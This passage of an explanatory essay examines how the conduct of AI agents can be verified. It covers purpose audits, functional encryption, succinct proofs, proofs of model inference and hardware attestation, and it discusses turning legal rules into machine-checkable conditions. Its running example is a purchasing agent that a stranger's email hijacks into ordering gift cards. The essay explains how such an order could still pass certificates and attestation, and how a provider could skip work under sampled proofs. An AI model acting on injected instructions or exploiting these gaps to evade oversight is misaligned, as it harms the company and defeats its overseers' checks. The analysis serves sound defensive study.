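The main example is a hospital physician who sends patients' X-rays to his own private practice for analysis, which hospital policy allows only for treatment. A diagnosis scores 12, and each step of delay multiplies that score by γ = 0.9. When the X-ray alone is not enough for a diagnosis, the practice's test produces one 80 per cent of the time. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, and sending it away first reduces this to 10.8. A log that shows a referral after a clear X-ray therefore reveals a violation, because nobody planning only for treatment would have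 made it. If the X-ray is unclear, a referral is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and doing nothing is worth 0. The physician would then refer the patient whether he wanted to treat her or collect the fee, so the log doesn't reveal his purpose.

Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that the physician's entire plan could be the same for treatment as for profit. That doesn't follow, because under their scores a physician who cared only about profit would refer the clear cases too. A long enough record might expose him, but if he refers only unclear cases, his record will look exactly like a conscientious physician's.

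An auditor using this method can sometimes prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed it. They think this matters little, because a person who passes the audit is at least behaving as the rule requires. That is less reassuring when the log doesn't cover everything that matters. With the price lists, for example, the harm may come from a phone call that no log records.

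The method also needs someone to model the workplace and score every action. In tests on a simplified hospital with three patients, one audit took up to 70 minutes on a laptop, although the researchers hadn't optimised their program. The result would not settle a GDPR case, because the law allows further uses that are compatible with the original purpose. Tschantz and colleagues' definition can help show which purpose an action served, but not whether two purposes are compatible.

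### Do people understand purpose this way?

Tschantz and colleagues also tested their definition with an online survey. Participants read about a hospital that shares medical records with outside specialists "only for the purpose" of treating the patient. In each of four scenarios, a case worker shared a record as part of a plan meant only to treat the patient or only to cut the hospital's costs. The specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed. The researchers received 207 completed surveys and excluded 20 participants who had answered simple factual questions wrongly. The table shows how many of the other 187 thought the case worker had obeyed the policy.

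| Goal of the plan | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Cut costs | 24% | 17% |

The case worker's goal affected participants' judgments far more than the outcome did. Most thought a case worker who meant to treat the patient had obeyed the policy even when the treatment failed, and that one who meant to save money had broken it even when the patient benefited.

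The researchers acknowledge most of the survey's limits. Every scenario mentioned a plan, which may have led participants to think in terms of plans, and the participants were paid volunteers with no policy to enforce. A minority also seemed to think that sharing a record with a specialist is for treatment whatever the case worker intended. Still, the survey is strong evidence against judging purpose by outcomes alone, and it supports the view that the same access can be proper under one plan and improper under another.

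A company could add an attribute such as "purpose: purchasing" to the encryption formula, but *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) points out that access systems usually treat purposes as identifiers with no defined meaning. Tschantz and colleagues similarly object to systems that attach purposes to job roles, since a person in the right role can still use the data for something else. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a more modest approach, in which software checks conditions such as deadlines and leaves questions of purpose and belief to other means.

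### Rules that mean "cannot read"

Some rules about purpose can be enforced without evidence of what the agent was planning. Suppose a company forbids its purchasing agent to use payroll data when choosing suppliers. If the agent doesn't need the data for anything else, the company can encrypt it and withhold the key. The agent then can't read the data, even if it is careless, badly trained or acting on a stranger's instructions. This protection is stronger than having a server refuse the agent's requests, because an attacker who captures the storage server gets only ciphertext.

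Encryption protects the encrypted copy of a file, but not the facts in it. If an agent without the key can work out a colleague's salary from expense claims, this doesn't violate semantic security, because the agent could have done so without the ciphertext. The agent might also get a program that holds the key to read the file for it.

Withholding a key also blocks proper uses. Tschantz and colleagues note that some hospitals let physicians open any record because refusing access in an emergency could be dangerous. These hospitals look for abuse afterwards. Similarly, the Leeds agent can't compare suppliers without reading the price lists, so "never use the lists for anything but purchasing" can't be replaced by "never read the lists".

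### Revealing only the answer

The company might not need to show the agent the lists. *Functional encryption*, which Boneh and colleagues set out to define formally, lets a key reveal only one chosen function of the encrypted data. If *x* is the set of price lists and *f* finds the cheapest supplier of paper, the agent's key gives it *f*(*x*), perhaps "A", without showing it any prices. Attribute-based encryption is a special case in which the function returns either the whole file or nothing.

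It turned out to be hard to define what it means for a key to reveal a function's answer and nothing else. The obvious definition uses a game in which the adversary chooses two messages for which its keys give identical answers, then tries to tell their ciphertexts apart. Boneh and colleagues showed that this definition is inadequate for some functions. If a function never gives the same answer for two different messages, the adversary has no two messages to choose, so even a scheme that reveals everything passes the test. Their alternative requires that someone given only the answer could simulate what the key holder sees.

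Functional encryption would greatly reduce what the agent can leak. If a stranger tricks it into forwarding everything it knows about paper prices, he learns only that A is cheapest. The company must still choose its functions carefully, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal the price. Suppose it issues keys on request, each revealing whether A's price for a ream is below a chosen amount. If the price is between £0 and £10.23, it has 1,024 possible values, and ten well-chosen keys will identify it exactly because each can halve the remaining possibilities.

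Functional encryption can limit an agent to the information its task requires, but it can't stop the agent from using that information for something else. An agent that learns only that A is cheapest could use this to place an order, or it could tell B, which could then cut its own price. Similarly, a function that returned only a licence plate's registered owner would still have given Van Buren what he was paid to find.

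## What proofs of computation and hardware attestation certify

Functional encryption can limit the Leeds agent to a correct answer about prices, but it gives others no evidence of what the agent did next. A *succinct proof* can supply some of that evidence. It is a short cryptographic proof that a computation satisfied a stated condition, and a verifier can check it without repeating the computation. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, is an alternative that takes less computation.

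### Statements and witnesses

A succinct proof lets a prover convince a verifier that some *witness* *w* satisfies a relation R(*x*, *w*). Both know the public data *x*, but *w* may be too long to send or too confidential to reveal.

Suppose supplier A wants assurance that a £900 order keeps the company within its monthly cap. The amount belongs in *x*, while the cap and the month's spending so far can stay in *w*. But the relation must tie *w* to *x*. If it required only that some total *t* satisfy *t* + 900 ≤ 5,000, the agent could choose *t* = 0 every time. So *x* should include commitments to the real cap and total, signed by whoever keeps those records, and the relation should require the values in *w* to open those commitments.

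The *soundness error* is the probability that a cheating prover gets the verifier to accept a statement for which no witness exists. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if someone who knew only that the statement was true could simulate everything the verifier sees. With a zero-knowledge proof, Supplier A would learn that the order fits under the cap, but not what the cap is or how much the company spends with B. A proof can be succinct without being zero-knowledge.

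It also matters whether a proof shows that a witness exists or that the prover knows one. In the earlier Schnorr example, the public key was 13 and the secret key was 7. Every valid public key has a matching secret key, so the verifier would learn nothing from a proof that one exists. A *proof of knowledge* shows that the prover knows the secret key.

Cryptographers define knowledge using an *extractor*, an algorithm that can compute the witness by running any successful prover repeatedly. Suppose the manager's device fixes *r* = 3 and then answers two different values of *c*. For *c* = 4 its answer is 9, as before. For *c* = 6 it is 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels *r*, and dividing the result by the difference between the two values of *c* gives (9 − 1) ÷ (4 − 6) = −4, which is the same as 7, the secret key,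 in this arithmetic. A device that can answer both challenges therefore has enough information to compute the key.

The same applies to the manager's approvals. Under Schnorr's signature scheme, a valid signature exists for every message, including orders she has never seen. Proving that her signature on an order exists therefore doesn't show that her key signed it, but proving that the agent has the signature is good evidence that it did.

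### From a rule to a polynomial

Gabbay proposes attaching succinct proofs to the actions of AI agents. His method turns a logical predicate into a polynomial that equals zero when the predicate is true and is positive when it is false. The value works like a penalty, and the translation follows a few rules:

- "*t* equals *u*" becomes (*t* − *u*)², which is zero only if the two are equal.
- "And" becomes a sum. Penalties are never negative, so a sum is zero only if every part is zero.
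- "Or" becomes a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.
- A range check, such as "*a* is below 1,500", gives 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

Code the suppliers A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The condition "*s* is A, B or C" then becomes

(*s* − 1)²(*s* − 2)²(*s* − 3)².

For A the first factor is zero, so the penalty is 0. For D it is 3² × 2² × 1² = 36.

The company's whole check adds two more terms. Let L be 0 if the order keeps the month's total within £5,000, H be 0 if the order is below £1,500, and M be 0 if the manager has approved it. Each is 1 otherwise. The full penalty is

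(*s* − 1)²(*s* − 2)²(*s* − 3)² + L + H × M.

| Order | Supplier term | L | H × M | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper from A | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 2. Gift cards from A | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 3. Each desk order | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 4. Mops from D | 36 | 0 | 0 × 1 | 36 |
| Chairs from A for £1,800, not approved | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Chairs from A for £1,800, approved | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

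The order for gift cards gets a perfect certificate. The order for mops can't get one, because the supplier's code is public and no witness can bring the penalty below 36. Buying mops in a flood and buying chairs without approval both fail, and the size of the penalty doesn't make one worse than the other.

The range checks need extra work, since a proof system can only add and multiply. One common method is to write the number in binary. After the paper order, £4,100 of the budget remains, and the prover writes 4,100 as 4,096 + 4 using thirteen binary digits. The condition that each digit *b* is 0 or 1 becomes *b*²(*b* − 1)² = 0. If the order had taken the total to £5,800, the remainder would be −800, and no set of binary digits adds up to a negative number.

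A subtler problem is that many proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime, so positive penalties can add up to zero. If the prime were 13, penalties of 2² and 3² would add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 0, and an order that broke two conditions would pass. Gabbay points to proof systems that handle integers directly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, instead enforces limits that keep every quantity too small for this to happen.

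### How a short proof can cover a long computation

Suppose the company wants to convince an auditor that the paper, the gift cards, one desk order and the mops all had zero penalty. Arrange the four penalties in a grid with columns *x* = 0 and 1 and rows *y* = 0 and 1, with the mops in the last position. The formula P(*x*, *y*) = 36*xy* gives the right value in every position. The penalties add up to 36, but the company claims that they add up to 0. A method called *sumcheck* exposes the lie:

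1. The company sends a formula for the column totals. The true formula is 36*x*, which gives 0 and 36. To support its claim, the company needs a formula whose two values add up to 0, such as 40*x* − 20.
2. The auditor picks a random number *r* and asks the company to justify its formula's value at *x* = *r*, as if the grid had a column there. The lines 36*x* and 40*x* − 20 cross only at *x* = 5, so unless *r* happens to be 5, the company now has another false claim to defend.
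3. The company sends a formula for the entries in that column, and the auditor picks a random row in the same way. This leaves a single value of P, which the auditor checks against a commitment that the company made to the grid beforehand.

Each round halves the size of the problem, so four orders take two rounds and a million take twenty. The auditor picks random numbers from a huge range, about 2¹²⁴ possibilities in Solberg's system, so the company has almost no chance of getting numbers that would let a false result pass.

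The prover can produce a single proof that anyone can check later by replacing the auditor's random numbers with hashes of everything it has sent so far. A cheating prover can then keep trying in private until a favourable number comes up, so the soundness error has to be small enough that a cheat is unlikely to succeed even after many attempts. Solberg puts the error at 2⁻¹⁰³. The probability of a cheat succeeding within 2⁶⁰ attempts would then be at most 2⁻⁴³, or about 1 in 9 trillion.

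### What is in a certificate

Gabbay's certificate has six fields:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π).

- *policyID* identifies the predicate and the version of the compiler, the program that turns it into polynomials.
- *action* is the proposed act, here the order.
- *pub* is the public data needed to check the act, such as the commitment to the month's total.
- *vk* and *paramsHash* identify the approved verification key and the settings of the proof system.
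- π is the proof.

The purchasing server has to compare the policy, key and settings with its own approved list. If it accepted whatever the agent named, a hijacked agent could attach a valid proof for a policy that permits everything.

According to Gabbay, π shows that there exists a *w* for which R(pub, *w*) = 0. Read strictly, this is too weak to show that the manager approved the £1,800 chair order, because her signature on it exists mathematically whether or not she ever made it. The proof system would also have to guarantee that the prover knows *w*, which many systems do.

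A certificate also depends on evidence that an act complies, so an agent may be unable to certify an act that does comply. Gabbay's predicate for powers of 2, for example, accepts a table showing that 2² = 4 only if the table also contains the steps 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, with pointers linking them. The entry 2² = 4 fails on its own, even though it is correct. Similarly, if the manager approved the chairs over the phone, the agent can't produce a certificate, because it has no signature to use as a witness.

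Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise, that the compiler is free of bugs, or that the proof system's settings were chosen properly. He writes that the specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone" and assigns the rest to governance and risk management. His paper is an outline, with no working system or measurements of the computing resources that proving requires.

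### Proofs that a model produced an output

Succinct proofs can also cover the agent's own computation. A language model calculates its reply from the text it receives and its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. In a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and later proves that the committed model gave a particular output on a particular input. Such a proof is useful partly because a provider could otherwise save money by secretly running a smaller model, as *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) points out.

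Solberg's statement covers the weights, the prompt, every word of the reply, and the rules for choosing words and deciding when to stop. It also includes a random number from the customer, which fixes the model's random choices so that the server can't select from several possible replies. Without the stopping rule, a server could cut an answer short and still prove that the model had produced it.

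The customer must get the commitment from a trustworthy source rather than the server, and know the complete prompt. If the provider added a hidden instruction at the start, the proof would cover a different prompt from the one the customer sent.

Even a statement this exact has a specification gap, because a customer who wanted the original model would get a valid proof about a similar one. Ordinary model software rounds its decimal arithmetic, and the results can change with the hardware or the order of the calculations. Solberg therefore builds a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the proof applies to that version. On a standard set of texts, its top choice for the next word or word fragment matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time.

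### How long the proofs take

The table below collects timings from Solberg, *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words). The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the timings show the range of results but don't support a ranking.

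| Proof system | Model | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 0.25 million weights | 14 seconds on a laptop | *Jolt Atlas* |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Solberg |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
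| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second | Solberg |

FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, normally checks only one token of output per proof, the one that follows a 1,024-token passage, so its speed is less impressive than it looks. Unlike Sable's, its proofs hide the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights completely, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

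*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called systems such as DeepProve early-stage infrastructure. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) then found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and described the overhead as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". Solberg's November results weaken that conclusion for occasional audits, since a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents in computing time. The conclusion still holds for everyday use, because the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and fills 134.8 MiB, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times a day. The measurements are the developer's own, although the code is public.

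Checking a sample of the computation takes much less work than checking all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a method that commits to a model's entire run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, so that providers can keep their software unchanged. Catching a provider that cheats on half the computation takes 105 random samples from each part of the run, which leaves a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of missing every bad piece. At the default settings, a provider can skip or replace just under half of the work in every response and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take more than six times as many samples.

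Song's proof shows that the provider *holds* a record of a compliant computation, so it must be a proof of knowledge. It isn't meant to show which machine did the work, or that information from outside tools was true.

That last exclusion matters most for the Leeds agent, because the stranger's email was part of the text the model received. An honest provider could prove that the approved model, given that email, ordered the gift cards. The proof would rule out a cheaper model or a tampered reply as the cause, but it would not make the purchase proper.

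### Hardware attestation

Zhou lists three ways to check that an agent ran the computation it declared: zero-knowledge proofs, replay and hardware attestation. In a replay, the verifier runs the model again on the recorded input and compares the results. If a substitute model gives a noticeably different answer in a fraction ε of cases, it passes *n* random replays with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an agent passes 100 replays, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most about 3 per cent. Replay works less well for models that don't reliably reproduce their outputs, and Zhou found that repeatability varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models.

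Attestation depends on a processor with a protected area called an *enclave*. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, the operating system and even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside it. A typical check has four steps:

1. The processor hashes the code as it loads it into the enclave. The digest is called a *measurement*.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
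3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the measurement with the digest of the code it approved.

If the Leeds agent creates its signing key inside the enclave and the report includes the matching public key, the purchasing server also knows that the approved code controls that key. A valid signature is then much stronger evidence that the approved code signed the order, because a thief who copied the agent's files couldn't sign orders elsewhere.

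Attestation avoids most of the computational overhead of a succinct proof because the code runs normally, but it requires more trust. Song points out that the verifier must rely on the chip maker's keys, its firmware (the chip's built-in software) and the enclave's resistance to leaks. A succinct proof depends on none of these, so a processor flaw can't undermine it.

The measurement also covers only what the processor hashed, so Zhou's warning about newly acquired tools applies to attested agents too. The company could add the tool list to the measurement, but not incoming emails, because the agent's job is to read text nobody has seen before. The stranger's message changed what the agent did without changing its code, so an attestation report made just after the gift card order would still match the approved measurement.

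### The category error argument

Otsuka and colleagues base their charge of a category error on a case like this one. A hijacked agent copies sensitive data out of a database it has permission to read. The enclave confirms that the agent's code is intact, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the agent held a valid authorisation. Both results are correct, but they don't reveal the theft.

A loyal agent and a hijacked one can pass the same check, so passing doesn't show which of them acted. A hijacked agent's gift card order could carry a certificate with zero penalty, a proof that the approved model wrote it, and a matching attestation report. Adding more checks of these kinds would not help, because the order could pass them for the same reason.

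Two other methods examine the agent more closely. Agent behavioral contracts set rules for what an agent may do and enforce them while it runs, but an agent with a bad goal can still obey every rule. SVIP uses a model's internal calculations to confirm which model produced an output, but it can't detect whether someone has manipulated the reasoning those calculations carry out.

Otsuka and colleagues are less consistent about how far the argument goes. They ask in their analysis whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically or whether human governance has to take over at this point, but in their conclusion they state as a finding that nobody can prove it. The example of the hijacked agent supports only the narrower claim that the existing checks don't prove intent.

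### Adding the missing context

One reply is that the gift cards passed because the predicate left out relevant context, which could be added. Let Q be 0 if an authorised employee signed a request that matches the order's item, quantity and delivery address, and 1 otherwise. Adding Q to the penalty raises it from 0 to 1 for the gift cards and leaves it at 0 for properly requested paper.

The company could also add an exception that permits the mop order. Let E be 0 if a pipe has burst, suppliers A, B and C are closed and the order is for £50 or less, and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the supplier term by E gives 36 × 0 = 0, so the mop order receives a certificate if a colleague signs the request. Choosing and wording such conditions is a separate problem, but the mathematics allows the company to add them.

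The reply is therefore right about these two purchases. Whether somebody at the company asked for an item is a fact about meaning and purpose, and a signed request is decent evidence of it. The "category error" objection is too strong if it means that a cryptographic check can never provide information about such facts.

But every new condition needs a value, and the proof shows only that the values satisfy the formula. Each value has to come from somewhere:

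| Condition | Likely source | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The item is paper | The supplier's product code | The supplier lists gift cards under stationery |
| The month's total is £900 | The company's spending record | Somebody placed an order by phone |
| A pipe has burst | A moisture sensor | A cleaner spilled a bucket |
| A, B and C are closed | Their published hours | One of them opened specially |
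| An employee wants the item for the office | Her signed request | She plans to take it home |
| The manager approved the order | Her signature | The agent hid a material fact from her |
| The agent's authority is still in force | The company's records | Nobody recorded that the office had closed |

A signature doesn't prove that the signed value is true. A second sensor or a photograph would make an error less likely, but someone would have to trust those too. Proofs of inference have the same limitation, which is why Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from what they certify.

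The richer predicate still helps, because the company can rely on a sensor, a product catalogue and its own staff instead of the agent's judgement, and it can inspect or question all of those. Under the original check, a stranger could get gift cards by fooling the agent with an email, but now he would also need a signed request from an employee, which is much harder to get.

Some facts have no obvious source. A sensor can't measure whether a reasonable buyer would have gone to D, or whether the company would have wanted the mops. The company could ask a person or another AI model to decide, then feed the answer into the predicate. If a model decides, a proof could certify which model gave the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

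The agent's own reason for acting is even harder to verify. Adding up the day's orders sends the desk order to the manager whatever the agent's reason was. But when a rule depends on the reason for an act, as with a search of the licence plate database, the verifier may not receive any data that shows the reason.

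## Turning a legal rule into a condition a machine can check

Gabbay's compiler turns a predicate into a polynomial, but somebody has to write the predicate first. As Bucci and Lu note, organisations state their policies in ordinary language, and translating them into operational rules takes interpretation. The Leeds programmer left out the phrase "supplies for the Leeds office" and turned a rule about large purchases into a test on single orders.

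A more careful programmer would have lost less. Legal philosophers have long argued about how much of the loss anyone could avoid.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called such doubtful cases "problems of the penumbra". He wrote that facts do not arrive already labelled, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies (quoted in the blog post *Hart contracts, not smart contracts*). In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of general words *open texture*.

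Hart gave two reasons for it: people who make a rule can't foresee every case, and they haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Until a child turns up with an electric toy car, nobody has decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's fun. The Leeds company may also never have decided whether keeping to its approved suppliers matters more than a dry floor. If it hasn't, the programmer can't find the answer in the company's instructions, however closely she reads them.

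A predicate has no penumbra of unclear cases. Suppose the park installs a gate that counts anything as a vehicle if it has a motor and weighs more than 50 kilograms. The gate will always let in the toy car and stop a heavy electric wheelchair. Its programmer has decided both cases, perhaps without thinking of the wheelchair.

Clear words can also give the wrong result. An ambulance is a vehicle, but few people would want the gate to stop one on its way to someone having a heart attack. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained that a rule generalises about what serves its purpose, and the generalisation doesn't hold in every case. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and *under-inclusive* because it does nothing about a screaming child.

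Schauer still defended rules, because people who pursue the purposes directly will make mistakes too, and those may do more harm than the rule's mistakes. This defence is strong for AI agents. If a company let its agent decide which purchases served the office, the agent would buy the mops, but a stranger could also talk it into something much worse than buying £900 of gift cards.

### Repairing the Leeds check

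As a prohibition, the check is under-inclusive because it allowed the gift cards and the desks, which it should have stopped. It is also over-inclusive if the agent should have bought the mops, which the check refused. Hart's idea of open texture explains only some of these errors. "Supplies" is open-textured, since gift cards for a staff raffle might count. "A, B or C" is clear, but the list still fails in the flood because, as Schauer argues, even a clear rule can give a result that doesn't serve its purpose.

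Requiring delivery to the Leeds office blocks the stranger's gift cards, but also a £200 chair for a Leeds employee who works from home.

For the desks, let *v* be what the agent has spent with one supplier over the past seven days, including the new order. The new condition is

*v* < 1,500 **or** the order carries the manager's approval.

The second desk takes *v* to £2,400, so it goes to the manager. But £700 of toner on Thursday also goes to the manager if the agent bought £900 of paper from the same supplier on Monday, even though the two purchases are small and unrelated. The rule would still miss desks bought more than a week apart, and a longer window would send the manager more unrelated purchases.

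An exception for orders of up to £50 when A, B and C are closed would let the agent buy the mops. It would also let the agent buy £45 of biscuits from a corner shop on a Sunday, though the office could have waited until Monday.

| Purchase | Original error | Repair | A new case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Gift cards | Wrongly accepts | Deliver only to the Leeds office | Refuses a home worker's chair |
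| 3. Desks | Wrongly accepts | Add up seven days' orders from each supplier | Sends routine toner to the manager |
| 4. Mops | Wrongly refuses | Allow £50 from anyone when A, B and C are closed | Accepts Sunday biscuits |

A condition added with "and", such as a caveat on a macaroon, can only narrow what the check accepts, so it can cause new wrongful refusals but no new wrongful acceptances. Adding an alternative with "or" has the opposite effect. A programmer can reduce both kinds of error by combining the two, provided the data distinguish good orders from bad ones. The original check's data did not do this for the paper and the gift cards.

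The repairs can still be worthwhile, because the company may prefer a few needless referrals to letting the gift cards through.

### Statutes written as programs

Some laws are much easier to translate. The best-known early attempt is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), in which Marek Sergot and five colleagues at Imperial College London encoded a large part of the 1981 Act. They chose it partly because it was relatively self-contained. A simplified version of the first rule shows how naturally the Act's structure fits:

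*x* is a British citizen **if** *x* was born in the United Kingdom, **and** the birth was on or after the date the Act took effect, **and** a parent of *x* was then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that would make him one, then checks each of that rule's conditions, which may depend on further rules. When it needs a fact that no rule supplies, such as Peter's place of birth, it prompts the user.

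Sergot and colleagues could write down where phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" fit in the Act, but not what would satisfy them, so they left those judgements to people. A program can do this by giving a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. The Act also leaves naturalisation to the Home Secretary's discretion, so a program can at most establish that she may grant it.

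The rule on abandoned babies caused a different difficulty. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having qualifying parents "unless the contrary is shown". A program can conclude from the lack of contrary evidence that the baby is a citizen, but it has to withdraw that conclusion if someone finds the parents. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion.

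Catala, a programming language for legislation, has this pattern of general rules and exceptions built in. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented it in *Catala* (2021). Each piece of code sits beside the passage of law it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. The researchers encoded French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. They also proved the core steps of Catala's compiler correct, so those steps preserve the program's meaning after people have agreed on it.

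*Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes a similar approach in M++, a language for writing the French tax code as programs that mirror the structure of the tax laws. The approach treats the tax code as though it were already a program that lawyers and accountants execute.

This works because much of tax and benefit law is a calculation. Another of Catala's test cases was section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude up to $250,000 of gain when they sell their home, or generally $500,000 for a couple filing jointly. They must have owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. A program can add up the months without error, but someone has to enter which months count. When a taxpayer divides her time between two houses, which one is her principal residence depends, under US tax regulations, on all the facts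 and circumstances.

The Leeds company's £5,000 cap resembles the arithmetic in section 121, while "supplies for the Leeds office" is closer to "principal residence". The evidence from Catala is encouraging for conditions like the cap. The bug in the French system shows that formal translation can bring software closer to the law than ordinary programming did.

### A legal concept as a security game

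Cryptographers have also tried to define a legal concept in their own terms. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019; an early version of a paper published in 2020) starts from the phrase "singling out" in the GDPR's explanatory text. The GDPR does not restrict anonymous data, but data are not anonymous if someone could reasonably be expected to identify a person in them by means "such as singling out". The law defines neither this phrase nor "purpose".

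An adversary *isolates* a record, in Cohen and Nissim's terms, if it produces a predicate that is true of exactly one person in the original dataset. Forbidding isolation seems the obvious definition, but it fails at once. Take 365 people chosen at random and guess "born on 15 March". If birthdays are evenly spread, the chance that exactly one of them matches is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

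The guesser has seen no data. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024), which builds on this work, points out that a rule requiring isolation to be very unlikely would therefore prohibit even a system that releases nothing.

Cohen and Nissim compare the adversary with such a guesser instead. A predicate's *weight* *w* is the probability that it matches a random member of the population. Someone who guesses a predicate of weight *w* isolates a record among *n* people with probability

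*n* · *w* · (1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻¹.

When *n* is 365, a description that fits one person in a million has a baseline probability of about 0.04 per cent of isolating a record. An adversary who isolates people 10 per cent of the time with descriptions that specific must have learned something from the released data. Cohen and Nissim call this *predicate singling out*. A data-release method is secure against it if no adversary can use the release to isolate a record with a probability significantly above the baseline for equally specific predicates.

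They then tested two well-known methods. *k*-anonymity blurs records until each looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. A hospital might replace a patient's exact postcode and year of birth with ranges that she shares with four other patients, giving *k* = 5. But publishers try to keep the data useful, so the blurred description may still be very detailed, matching those five patients and hardly anybody else. The adversary takes that description and adds a condition that one person in five meets, such as a birthday within a particular 73 days. If the birthdays are independent and evenly spread, the combined description picks out exactly one of the five patients with probability

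5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴ ≈ 41%.

Guessing an equally specific description would almost never work, so *k*-anonymity fails the test under mild assumptions about the data and the blurring.

*Differential privacy* passes. It adds randomness so that changing one person's record has little effect on what the method releases. For any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a differentially private method M satisfies

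Pr[M(*x*) ∈ S] ≤ eᵋ · Pr[M(*x*′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of protection. A description that fits one person in the dataset and almost nobody outside it is overfitted to that dataset, and differential privacy limits overfitting. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the adversary's chance of isolating one of the 365 people with a one-in-a-million description is at most 365 × 2.72 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.1 per cent.

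A method that makes personal data anonymous must prevent singling out, so it must at least pass this test. Failure is therefore strong evidence that a method does not anonymise data as the GDPR requires. A method that passes may still not meet the requirement, because an attacker may identify people in other ways, such as by linking records to outside information. The test also assumes that the records are independent random samples, which many real records are not.

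Passing is also weak evidence because two releases can each pass but together reveal someone's record. In one of Cohen and Nissim's examples, the first release is an encryption key computed from part of the data, and the second is a person's record encrypted under that key.

The argument depends on the formal test being no stricter than the law. Cohen and Nissim defend this by pointing out that most of their assumptions make the adversary's task harder. For example, the adversary knows nothing about the particular dataset beyond the release, so a method that fails against it would also fail against a better-informed one. Their use of weight makes the test stricter, but they justify it because, without it, a method that published somebody's full record 20 per cent of the time could still pass by staying below the 37 per cent baseline.

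An EU advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, had reached different conclusions. It found that *k*-anonymity removed the risk of singling out, but said only that differential privacy "may not" leave such a risk. Cohen and Nissim argue against using the Working Party's view of *k*-anonymity to infer what regulators meant by "singling out", because no mathematical analysis supported that view and because defining privacy as whatever a particular technique provides has gone badly before. They accept that others could formalise the same legal text differently.

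*Anonymization*, a review of the field, notes that formal definitions such as differential privacy still apply to the method of release, whereas the law applies to the data, often in context. This mismatch weakens Cohen and Nissim's one-way argument less than it would weaken a claim of full equivalence. The Leeds company can use its predicate in the same one-way manner, treating an order that breaks the £5,000 cap as unauthorised without assuming that every order under the cap is authorised.

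### Measurable stand-ins

If a rule depends on something nobody can measure, the people writing it can use something measurable instead. The Leeds company did this when it chose £1,500 as the point at which a purchase deserves the manager's attention.

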